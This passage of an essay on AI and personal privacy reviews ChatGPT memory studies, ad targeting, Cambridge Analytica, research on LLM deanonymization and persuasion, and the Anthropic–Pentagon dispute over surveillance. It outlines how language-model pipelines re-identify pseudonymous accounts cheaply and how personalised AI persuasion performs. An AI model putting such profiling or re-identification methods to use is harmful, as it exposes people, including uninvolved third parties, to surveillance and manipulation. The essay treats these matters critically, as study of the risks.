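When OpenAI introduced memory in 2024, it said it was taking steps to steer ChatGPT away from "proactively remembering sensitive information", such as health details, unless the user explicitly asked. According to Dash and colleagues, its help page still said something similar in January 2026. The current version instead says that sensitive information "can appear in Memory if you share it with ChatGPT". It advises users to review their settings or use a temporary chat, which doesn't create memories. OpenAI's help page *Your Year with ChatGPT*, which covers another feature, still has the older wording.

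Both statements could be true, because training a model to avoid something makes the model less likely to do it but doesn't rule it out. The newer wording describes the product more accurately, but it leaves users to protect themselves from notes they may not know exist.

If ChatGPT had been banned from saving any health notes, the woman in Axios's story would have missed her fifth vaccination. ChatGPT could ask "should I remember this for next time?" before saving a sensitive fact. That would keep most of the benefit, and people would consent to something specific. OpenAI could also keep different kinds of information apart. Its ChatGPT Health feature already has a separate memory for health conversations, and since August 2025 users have been able to restrict memory to a single project. Such separation fits Nissenbaum's account of privacy, because someone who discusses an illness in one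 setting may not want it to influence a conversation about work.

### A larger and more mundane sample

Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* reports a similar analysis of 12,112 saved memories from 766 users, including people in India, Brazil and Pakistan. Garimella used GPT-5 to label the memories. Only 0.6% showed any sign that the user had asked for them, which supports the main finding of Dash and colleagues.

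About 65% of the entries in Garimella's sample contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working habit. Part of the apparent conflict with the smaller study, by Dash and colleagues, comes from the different categories the two used. Garimella would class "User wants concise replies" as mundane, while Dash and colleagues would class it as psychological information. Their participants were also heavy users, with about 32 entries per person among those who had any, compared with 16 in Garimella's sample.

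He put 84 entries, or 0.7%, in a "highly sensitive" group that covers subjects such as addiction, trauma and immigration status. This group is much narrower than the GDPR's list, so the figure isn't comparable with the 7% above. In some of the entries, ChatGPT saved one user's database username and password, and another's full list of psychiatric drugs with doses.

Garimella found that 703 entries, from more than a quarter of the users, mentioned third parties. The entries included children's names and ages, spouses' employers, and the behaviour of former partners. These people don't know that the entries exist and can't delete them.

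Entries that seem harmless alone can also identify someone when combined. Garimella's example is a person from Berlin who is a senior data engineer at the software company SAP and whose wife, Maria, is expecting their second child. He thinks a couple of LinkedIn searches would probably find that person. Of the 577 users with at least three entries, GPT-5 rated 83% at medium risk of identification and 2.3% at high risk.

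Nobody has checked GPT-5's ratings thoroughly, and Garimella says some of the results may be wrong. He also says the whole analysis took a few hours and cost less than $10. A company that wanted to sort its users by their debts or illnesses could presumably do it just as cheaply.

### Rewording the question

Dash and colleagues propose a tool called Attribution Shield to give users more control. It predicts what ChatGPT might save from a message and suggests a less personal version. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" They adapted openly available language models for the tool, using data from only five of the participants. These models are small enough to run outside OpenAI's systems, so a user could see the prediction and the suggested rewording before sending anything to OpenAI.

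The researchers tested the tool on about 36 questions. GPT-4o rated 94% to 100% of the reworded questions as revealing less about the user than the originals, depending on how the researchers had adapted the model. The researchers themselves judged that about nine in ten still got a useful answer.

The test was small, and it measured only which version sounded less personal, not whether ChatGPT would still save a memory. The Nirvana example suggests that it might, since "bands like Nirvana" is already an impersonal request. OpenAI would still know which account had asked about quitting cannabis. The tool also removes the kind of information that makes memory useful, since someone who wants advice suited to their own situation has to describe it.

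### Training on chats

ChatGPT's memory affects one user's later chats, while training on conversations changes the model that everyone uses. OpenAI trains on chats from the Free, Plus and Pro plans by default, and may also use remembered information. Users can opt out by turning off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone".

ChatGPT users have to opt out of model training, and opting out covers only new conversations, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training*. The same page says that OpenAI doesn't train on data from its business products by default. Companies therefore get the default that privacy advocates usually want for everybody, probably because they wouldn't buy the product without it.

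OpenAI argues in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that training on chats about real problems makes its models more accurate, more capable and safer. This is plausible, since test questions written by employees can't cover everything that people ask. But the same argument would justify an opt-in equally well if enough users agreed. The default matters because many people never change default settings, and a company can't tell whether they have agreed or just haven't looked.

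OpenAI has hundreds of people reading real ChatGPT conversations through contractors, according to The Insider's *Реклама в ChatGPT подбирается по личным данным пользователей, которые загружают рекламодатели*, a Russian summary of reporting by the American outlet 404 Media. Users may not have considered that people might read their messages, even if they have thought about a machine processing them.

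Deleting a ChatGPT chat doesn't necessarily delete a saved memory made from it, and deleting the memory doesn't delete the chat. To remove a fact completely, a user has to delete it wherever it appears in the summary, saved memories, chats, uploaded files and connected apps. OpenAI may then keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the subject up but deletes nothing from the original source.

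### Other companies' rules

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), Jennifer King and colleagues compared the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept chats indefinitely. The researchers could not be certain about the training because they relied on the policies, which often left out essential information.

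Until August 2025, Anthropic was an exception and generally didn't train on chats from its consumer products. It then asked users whether it could, saying the data would help it build safer and more capable models. If they agreed, Anthropic would keep their data for five years instead of 30 days. Both changes applied only to new and resumed chats. The switch for allowing training was already on in the window where users made this choice, so anyone who clicked "accept" without reading agreed to both the training and the longer storage.

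Google also saved adults' chats with its Gemini chatbot by default in 2025, and deleted them after 18 months unless the user picked another period. When human reviewers had seen a chat, Google kept it for up to three years, even if the user deleted the original. At the time, it told users it didn't use Gemini chats to choose ads.

Meta went further in October 2025, when it announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalize posts and ads on Facebook and Instagram from 16 December. It said it would leave out sensitive subjects such as health, religion and politics. Users could adjust their ad preferences but could opt out only by not talking to the assistant. Meta did not introduce the change in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea at first, which suggests that privacy law influenced its decision.

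### Ads in ChatGPT

OpenAI started testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. The ads appear below answers for adults on the Free plan and the paid Go plan. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that the system can use past chats and memory to choose ads when a user has personalization switched on.

According to AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You*, a language model called the orchestrator, separate from the one that answers questions, condenses the conversation into a short text and retrieves ads that might fit. It first evaluates whether an ad would be useful to the user and only then considers its value to the advertiser. For example, someone planning a trip to Yosemite would normally be a good target for a hotel ad, but they might see an ad for hiking shoes instead if they mentioned in an earlier chat that they had already booked a room.

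OpenAI promises that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers and don't appear near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics. Advertisers don't see anyone's chats or memories, and receive only totals such as the number of clicks. These protections mainly limit what advertisers learn, and OpenAI still uses the profile to decide who sees which ads. The Insider reports that advertisers can also upload lists of email addresses or phone numbers they already have for OpenAI to match with its accounts, as long as more than 25,000 match. OpenAI told 404 Media that it usually deletes these lists within a day and doesn't show advertisers which users matched.

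It's less clear how much of this people have chosen. AdExchanger describes personalized ads as opt-in, whereas Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers that its ads are for the* good of humanity describes them as opt-out. Cornelißen's *ChatGPT-Werbung* (2026) reports that OpenAI's European privacy policy relies on consent for personalized ads, but on "legitimate interest", a legal ground that doesn't require consent, for ads based on the current chat. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* also reports that OpenAI will ask people to opt in before personalized ads begin, but doesn't say where this applies.

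The only downside of refusing personalization is less relevant ads. Free users who refuse ads altogether get fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation. This penalty is much milder than the one in Hibbard's full opt-out, but it falls on the people least able to pay for a subscription.

Digiday quotes Samantha Jacobson, an OpenAI vice president, arguing at an advertising conference that ads pay for access for people who can't afford a subscription. She also said that "knowing who the person is" matters less than it used to, because what someone is trying to do at the moment is more important. If she's right, OpenAI could leave memories out of ad selection and lose little, but the Yosemite example suggests that past chats are more valuable to it than she implies.

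### How a profile acquires a new purpose

When OpenAI announced ChatGPT's memory in 2024, it said it might use memories to improve its models but didn't mention advertising. Two years later, its ad system could use those memories for anyone who had personalization switched on, and OpenAI hadn't needed to collect any new data for this.

A profile is easy to reuse because the facts that help someone serve a person also help someone sell to them. One entry in Dash and colleagues' study describes a user as having "a strong desire to make meaningful changes in his life". ChatGPT can use this to give him better advice, but a gym, a recruiter or a seller of worthless courses could use it to decide when to approach him. Garimella lists similar facts, such as that someone is managing debt or trying to stop drinking. Knowing a person's vulnerabilities can be more profitable than knowing what would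 be good for them, as in Gorman and Armstrong's simulation.

The limits on what a company does with the note are in its policies and software, not in the note itself, and the company can change them when it needs money, gets new owners or sees its competitors change theirs. Digiday reports that OpenAI is aiming for $2.5 billion in ad revenue, and doubts whether the company's promises will hold if the target becomes hard to reach. An outsider can also impose a new purpose, as when a court orders a company to hand over chats.

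European law tries to deal with this by requiring companies to collect data for specified purposes and not use it later in incompatible ways. Asking for consent again, as OpenAI does for personalized ads in Europe, is clearly better than not asking. But by then a user may have years of notes in the system and have forgotten most of them. Suppose Ruth told ChatGPT in 2024 that she was worried about money. When OpenAI asks her about personalized ads in 2026, she probably thinks of her recent shopping, and nothing in the question reminds her of that conversation. If she declines, OpenAI still has the notes and can ask again.

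Expiry dates would protect her better. ChatGPT needs the details of a trip only until it is over, and a budget only until the money worries have passed. OpenAI's newest memory system detects when information goes out of date but doesn't necessarily delete it. In OpenAI's example, the system changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over.

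## Cambridge Analytica and the uses of a personal profile

In 2014, a personality quiz on Facebook collected data about tens of millions of people who had never taken it. Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, paid for the quiz and used the results to profile American voters. The scandal made many people fear that a company with a detailed enough profile of them could change how they vote. Regulators have established fairly well what the firm took, but that doesn't show how much power a profile gives its holder. Recent experiments with language models are better evidence on that question than anything Cambridge Analytica did.

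### The quiz and its users' friends

In *Opinion of the Commission*, Commissioner Phillips set out the facts for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American consumer protection agency, when it ruled against Cambridge Analytica in 2019. The firm had gone bankrupt and didn't contest the case, so the FTC accepted its own lawyers' account without testing it at a hearing.

Cambridge Analytica and its affiliate SCL Elections worked with Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher at the University of Cambridge who already had a Facebook app. Facebook then let apps collect data about a user's friends as well as the user. In April 2014 it announced that it would stop this, but it gave existing apps another year, which made Kogan's app valuable.

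A survey company recruited Americans, who each received a few dollars to answer questions and let the app download their Facebook data. Half of them initially refused to share the data. The app then began displaying the promise that "we will NOT download your name or any other identifiable information". The promise was false because the app downloaded each user's Facebook ID, a unique identifier that leads to their profile.

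Between 250,000 and 270,000 Americans agreed. Through them, the app collected the names, birth dates, cities and "likes" of 50 to 65 million friends, including at least 30 million identifiable people in the United States. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), also investigated. Its final letter to Parliament, ICO (2020), cites Facebook's estimate that the app collected data about up to 87 million people worldwide through about 300,000 app users. Only 1,040 people in Britain used it, according to one of Facebook's counts, but it collected data about at least 1 million.

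Nobody asked the friends for consent, and most of them had no reason to know the app existed. The FTC found that Cambridge Analytica had deceived the people who used the app, but its complaint didn't accuse the firm of treating their friends unfairly. A law against deception does much less to protect people a company never spoke to. The FTC's separate case against Facebook came closer to addressing the friends' grievance, since it concerned whether users could control their own data.

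### From likes to personality scores

Kogan's method followed research at Cambridge's Psychometrics Centre on predicting personality from Facebook likes. Michal Kosinski and colleagues published an influential study of this kind in 2013, and Wu Youyou and colleagues published another in 2015.

The quiz answers gave each person a score on five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A program then learned which likes went with which scores. For example, liking the film *How to Lose a Guy in 10 Days*, George W. Bush and hip-hop could indicate a conservative and conventional personality. Kogan could then use the program to score the quiz takers' friends from their likes, without any quiz answers.

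A single like is weak evidence, but a program can combine many. Suppose half of all users are above average in openness, but 60% of those who like a certain page are. Liking the page multiplies the odds by 60/40, or 1.5. Liking five unrelated pages of this kind would multiply them by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and raise the probability to 88%. Real likes overlap a lot (people who like one metal band tend to like others), so the true gain is smaller. Kogan generally wanted at least ten likes before he trusted a score.

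Phillips reports the researchers' claim that their algorithm could potentially predict someone's personality better than co-workers, friends, family or even a spouse. But this claim is about personality scores, and a model can learn someone's personality without being able to predict their moral choices, as in Su and colleagues' study.

The method creates a problem for any consent contract. Even if the quiz takers had given properly informed consent, the program built from their data would have worked on everyone else too. Hibbard's full opt-out has the same weakness. If C refuses to take part but millions of similar people agree, a system could guess C's values from a little information about C. Leaving C out of the training data wouldn't prevent this, so C would need a rule against making the guess.

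### What the firm's methods amounted to

Cambridge Analytica advertised "over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans". The ICO went through 42 computers, 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents, and thought the claim was probably an exaggeration. The firm did hold a lot of data, most of it bought from commercial brokers, but the amount varied greatly from person to person. For about 30 million people, it had some 570 data points on likes.

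Its staff analysed this data with free, widely used software, testing different algorithms to see which predicted best. The ICO found no sign of any special technology. The predictions had some success on people whose data the firm had used to build its models, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else, including the friends, who had never answered the quiz. Employees questioned the predictions' reliability in internal messages, and worried about the gap between the firm's public claims and its actual work.

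The firm matched the Facebook data to voter records by name, date of birth and location. It then scored people on traits such as partisanship and grouped similar people as possible advertising targets. The ICO suspected that some of this was used for advertising in the 2016 presidential election, but couldn't determine which data, if any, went into which part of a campaign. It concluded that Kogan's data could not have played a role in the Brexit referendum, because what he shared with the firm was about American voters.

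Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) complains that supporters of Brexit presented this letter as proof that nobody had done anything wrong, although its scope was limited. The penalties make that reading hard to defend. In 2018 the ICO announced that it intended to fine Facebook £500,000, the maximum, for failing to safeguard people's information or be open about how others harvested it. Facebook paid in 2019. The ICO also took SCL Elections to court for ignoring an enforcement notice, and the company was fined £18,000. Its director, Alexander Nix, was banned from running companies for seven years. In the United States, Facebook agreed to a $5 billion penalty for violating an earlier FTC privacy order.

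The FTC also required Nix and Kogan to destroy the algorithms they had derived from the data. This was sensible, since deleting data doesn't delete the models built from it, but it came late. Facebook had demanded deletion in December 2015, and Kogan and SCL had certified that they had complied. But the FTC found that some people or organisations still had the data or models built from it.

So the regulators' documents show a serious violation of privacy, but they give little reason to believe that the firm could control voters.

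### Inferring facts from ordinary text

Kogan needed a quiz, a large set of likes and Facebook's permission, but a language model can work from anything a person has written. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites 2023 work by Robin Staab and colleagues showing that language models can infer someone's location, occupation and income from ordinary text with high accuracy. In 2025, Yuntao Du and colleagues reported 85% to 92% accuracy for AutoProfiler, a system of four AI agents that extracts sensitive facts from accounts under made-up names.

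If Ruth complains on a forum that a tram strike made her late for her shift on the ward, a model can guess that she works in a hospital and lives in one of a few cities. A skilled investigator could do the same, but a model can do it cheaply for thousands of people.

Lermen and colleagues then tested whether such clues are enough to identify someone. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, summarised their posts, and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web search tried to identify the users. It got 226 right (67%) and 25 wrong, and mostly declined to guess about the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

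The researchers also tested the agent on real interviews. Anthropic had published partly redacted transcripts in which 125 scientists described how they use AI. Of the 33 who talked about their past research, the agent named 11. The researchers think it was right about nine, but they can't be certain because they had to check the matches by hand. Still, the result supports Park and colleagues' decision not to release their own interviews, which were far more personal.

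### Matching people at scale

For larger tests, Lermen and colleagues replaced the agent with a fixed procedure. A language model summarises what each account reveals, a search finds the accounts with the most similar summaries, and a stronger model compares the best candidates and assigns a confidence score to the match. They used this to look for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. With the confidence threshold set so that 99% of the proposed matches were right, the procedure found 45% of the owners, compared with 0.1% for an older statistical method.

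A list of someone's preferences may identify them even if a company removes their name from it. In another test, the procedure used only people's opinions about films to match their comments in one Reddit community to their comments in others. When 90% of its matches were correct, it found 3% of the users who had mentioned just one film in both places, but 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

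These tests probably overstate the danger to people who try to stay anonymous. Someone who links to their own LinkedIn page isn't being careful about what they reveal. The main tests also assumed that the right person was always somewhere among the candidates, which a real attacker wouldn't know. If π is the share of people who do have a match there, then

share of guesses that are right = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

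where T is how often the attacker correctly identifies someone who has a match, M is how often the attacker picks the wrong candidate for such a person, and F is how often the attacker names somebody when no match exists. Suppose T is 50% and both M and F are 3%. If everyone has a match, 94% of the guesses are right. If one person in ten has a match, this falls to 62.5%, and if one in a hundred does, to 14%.

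An attacker can respond by guessing only when very confident. Lermen and colleagues calculate that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, one version of their procedure would still find about 9% of those people, and 90% of its guesses would be right. They tested too few people to support this, because it would require no more than about one false match per million people without a true match, and they tested only about 5,000 such people.

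Re-identification by language model isn't especially cheap compared with the Cambridge Analytica and SCL Elections project, on which the companies spent a little over $500,000, or roughly 2 cents for each identifiable American. The change is in who can do it. Facebook could shut out apps like Kogan's by changing its rules, but no single company controls everything people have written in public. Platforms can limit bulk downloads, and AI companies can try to detect misuse. Lermen and colleagues doubt that detection will work well, because each step looks like ordinary summarising or searching.

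Third parties are no better off than they were in 2014. Ruth can delete her own accounts, but a model can still read her sister's posts about her.

### Whether a profile helps to persuade someone

An organisation that knows who Ruth is and what she cares about might be able to find the arguments most likely to persuade her. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 900 people in short online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents were told the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

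Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The table shows how each kind of opponent changed the odds that a participant would agree more with the other side afterward, compared with a human opponent who had no personal data.

| Opponent | Without personal data | With personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Human | (baseline) | −15.7% |
| GPT-4 | +21.9% | +81.2% |

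Only the last figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. But it compares an AI system that had personal data with a human who didn't, so it combines the effect of the data with the effect of using GPT-4. Comparing the two GPT-4 conditions isolates the effect of the data, and the odds are 48.7% higher with personal data (1.812/1.219). The original article reported this difference as significant (P = 0.04). Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, attribute that to a calculation error and give the correct value as P = 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%, which is consistent with both no effect and more than double the odds.

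*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger experiments, in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with language models. The experiments tested three ways of using personal data. In the simplest, the model saw the person's initial opinion and their explanation of it. The other two also used nine demographic and political facts about the person, one to train the model and the other to choose the possible reply that seemed most likely to persuade them.

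On average, personalisation moved opinions an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no personalisation method added more than 1 point. Telling the model to provide plenty of facts and evidence had about five times the effect, raising the average shift from 8.3 points to 10.6.

After the correction, these studies don't really conflict. Salvi and colleagues' result is compatible with a small benefit, which is what the larger study found. Other evidence is mixed but mostly consistent with this. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which political messages that GPT-4 tailored using up to nine personal attributes worked no better than a good generic message. In another, simulated users predicted that personalised chatbots would make people behave in more environmentally friendly ways, but real people's behaviour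 didn't change. People found advertisements slightly more persuasive when the advertisements were matched to their personalities, which is close to what Cambridge Analytica was selling.

### Persuasion without a profile

AI systems can be very persuasive without knowing much about their audience. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with elite debaters and professional canvassers. On political issues, the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for hours, and 5.9 points further than the canvassers. In a separate test, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to an AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers.

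The advantage seems to come from how much the AI systems wrote. They wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the systems to short messages at human speed, they were only as persuasive as the debaters, who by then had received extra coaching. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

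The number of claims a system makes may help explain why personal data adds so little. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that making more claims may increase the chance that a person comes across the argument that suits them. Predicting which argument will work is less important when a system can make 37 claims in a quarter of an hour. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so information about the other person could have been more useful for choosing arguments. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the difference between the two studies' results could also be due to chance.

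### What the experiments leave out

The experiments compare a persuader who has a file on someone with one who doesn't, but both can read what the person writes during the conversation. If Ruth says she opposes a new road because of her son's asthma, even a system without a file can talk about air quality. So the small effect of personalisation is what the file adds to whatever people reveal as they talk.

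The files also held only six demographic facts, or nine and a paragraph of opinion. ChatGPT keeps much more detailed notes about its regular users, which can include their debts, illnesses and hopes. More data alone might not help, as with Peng and colleagues' digital twins, but someone trying to sell Ruth a loan might need only one fact, such as that she is afraid of losing her house.

A profile can also help a campaign decide whom to approach. An experiment that gives everybody a conversation can't measure this benefit. AggregateIQ, a Canadian firm that placed advertisements for SCL, used categories based on how persuadable voters were to decide whom to target. Suppose a campaign can pay for 1,000 conversations and 10% of voters are undecided. If it picked people at random, it would reach about 100 undecided voters. If it used a profile and half the people it picked were undecided, it would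 reach 500, giving it five times as many chances to change a vote with the same arguments.

None of the experiments tested a long relationship either. The persuaders in the 2026 study were strangers to the people they talked to. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted those people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the effect of talking to an AI system had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring about a single conversation, but an assistant that Ruth talks to every day could return to a subject whenever the effect wore off. It could also track which approaches had worked on her, much as Gorman and Armstrong's simulated recommender did.

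The UK AI Security Institute, which funded the 2026 study, doesn't allow the researchers to share most of the transcripts, partly because transcripts labeled with how much each conversation changed someone's mind could be used to train more persuasive systems. A company that runs a popular assistant already has years of conversations with each regular user, and can often see from later ones what the user decided to do.

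## Government access to personal data and to AI that analyses it

Governments can also buy the records that companies keep about people, demand them from those companies, and pay for AI systems to analyse them. In early 2026, the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, declared Anthropic a risk to national security after a disagreement about such analysis.

### What each side asked for

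American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

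Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused, and explained why in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence but calls mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He argues that where such surveillance is legal, it is only because the law hasn't caught up with AI. For example, he writes, the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. He also had a technical reason, which he had given the department in private emails, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

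The talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon apparently ended over the use of bought data. The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown* summarises reports by the *New York Times* and the *Atlantic* that the department's negotiator, Emil Michael, wanted permission to process commercial data about Americans, including location and browsing records. The *Atlantic* also listed chatbot queries, search histories and card payments. Anthropic offered to let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the main law on eavesdropping for intelligence. In return, it wanted a binding promise that the department would not use Claude on commercial data about Americans, but the department refused.

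The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans (which is illegal)", according to the radio station WFMD. His statement and the press reports could both be accurate if the department doesn't count analysing bought data as surveillance. Anthropic does count it, and permission for "all lawful uses" would cover such analysis as long as it's legal.

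### The government's case

The department mainly argues that the government should decide, because voters elect the president and Congress, Congress makes the laws, and nobody elected Anthropic. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Amodei agrees that the military makes military decisions, and says his two exceptions concern broad types of use rather than particular operations. But ruling out a type of use also rules out every operation of that type.

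The department also worried about reliability. Michael said Anthropic had told it in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, though Anthropic said it had no objection to the operation. Separately, Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which Anthropic said had been using the ordinary commercial version. Even so, an officer who depends on a system needs to know in advance what it will refuse. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but thinks a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates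 too much uncertainty.

Governments also have good reasons to want the data. Bang and Gallagher report in *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI's role in mass surveillance* that it can provide valuable intelligence about terrorists, criminals and foreign adversaries, and that government task forces have warned for decades that American agencies would fall behind if they ignored such sources.

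Experts quoted in Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) disagree about how much the rules are to blame for the dispute. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, thinks the Pentagon already has adequate policies on AI and autonomous weapons, and that the dispute was mostly about personalities and politics. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security thinks it is reasonable for the Pentagon to want full control within the law, but says the lack of clear rules breeds distrust. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment wants neither the Pentagon nor a company to write the rules.

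Feldstein's position seems the most convincing for personal data. The government is right that a company is a poor substitute for a legislature, but its argument is strongest when "lawful" means that elected representatives considered a practice and allowed it. Congress has never set clear limits on how agencies can use AI and bought data, so here "lawful" often means only that nobody has prohibited the practice.

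### What happened next

On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company, including business unrelated to their military work. OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon that evening, accepting "all lawful purposes" but keeping the right to build technical safeguards. As first reported by Axios, the agreement did not explicitly rule out the analysis of bought data.

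Hegseth had used two different laws, and Anthropic challenged both. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly in its favour on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism without first giving it a chance to respond. The law in her case covers sabotage by an "adversary", and she saw no evidence that Anthropic was one. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a new contract.

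A federal appeals court in Washington, DC, voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the other designation. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the second law covers risks from "any person", so the government didn't have to show hostile intent. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions but thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed. The dissenting judge read the law as requiring malicious intent, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports.

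The department can therefore exclude Claude from its own contracts, but Lin's ruling still blocks the government-wide ban. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Both cases are about how the government may treat a supplier, and neither ruling settles whether the government may use AI to analyse data it has bought about Americans.

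The facts of the case also suggest that Anthropic's restriction gave people little protection. Once the department has Claude running on its systems, Anthropic can't see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. This helped Anthropic's case in San Francisco, since a company with no access can't sabotage a system during an operation. But it also means Anthropic couldn't have found out if an official was using Claude to profile Americans. Training Claude to refuse such requests would protect people better than a clause in a contract, but the appeals court treated Anthropic's ability to build in refusals as a reason the department could exclude the company.

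### What it costs to read everyone's records

Governments have long had more records than their officials could read. A location log, a list of visited websites and a card statement may each look harmless, but comparing them can reveal that a person is ill or has been meeting a journalist. Doing this by hand takes hours, and most people were protected because no official had a reason to spend that long on them. That protection is weaker now that a language model can do much of the work.

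Suppose an agency has a year of records about each person, and assume that:

- each person generates 200 records a day, such as location points, web pages and payments
- a record is about 15 words long, or 20 tokens (the pieces of text by which AI companies usually charge)
- a language model costs $0.50 per million tokens it reads
- a human analyst reads 250 words a minute and costs $50 an hour

One person's records for a year then come to 1.46 million tokens, or about 1.1 million words. Processing them with the model costs 73 cents. The analyst needs 73 hours and costs $3,650, 5,000 times as much. Processing a year's records for 340 million Americans would cost about $250 million with the model. With analysts, it would take more than 12 million people working full time for a year and cost about $1.2 trillion.

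These assumptions are illustrative, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. If the model cost ten times as much, the total would be $2.5 billion, which a large government could still afford. Lermen and colleagues' agent, which also searched the web, cost only a few dollars per account. The comparison with human analysts exaggerates the change, because agencies already use search tools and statistics to decide which records to read. The estimate also leaves out the price of the data.

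A larger omission is the cost of mistakes. If the model wrongly flagged 1% of Americans as suspicious, that would be 3.4 million people. Spending an hour on each would cost $170 million, about two-thirds as much as the whole analysis. An agency could save money by skipping this step, but the people it had wrongly flagged would suffer the consequences.

### Buying data

Data brokers collect information from advertising markets and other commercial tracking systems, then repackage and sell it. The Defense Department is one of their customers. Bang and Gallagher report that Senator Ron Wyden also named the tax authority, the FBI and the border agency as buyers of phone location or browsing data.

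The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches, so police usually need a warrant to search someone's home. The amendment gives much less protection to records people have handed to a business. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court made an exception for detailed location histories, ruling that police generally need a warrant to obtain them from a phone company.

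American agencies have not treated this as a limit on buying data. A 2022 report from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the country's intelligence agencies, found that the agencies considered data from brokers "publicly available information" that they could acquire and analyse without a warrant. It also warned that such data can reveal intimate facts about people and that officials could misuse it to pry into private lives. On the agencies' view, police who need a warrant to get Ruth's movements from her phone company could buy a similar record from a broker without one. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to close this gap, but the Senate did not pass it.

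Ruth may have agreed to let a weather app use her location and even, in the fine print, to let the app sell it. Under Nissenbaum's account of privacy, her agreement doesn't settle whether an intelligence agency should have that data. She shared her location to find out whether it would rain, and the norms of that exchange don't include passing it to the agency.

### Demanding chat records

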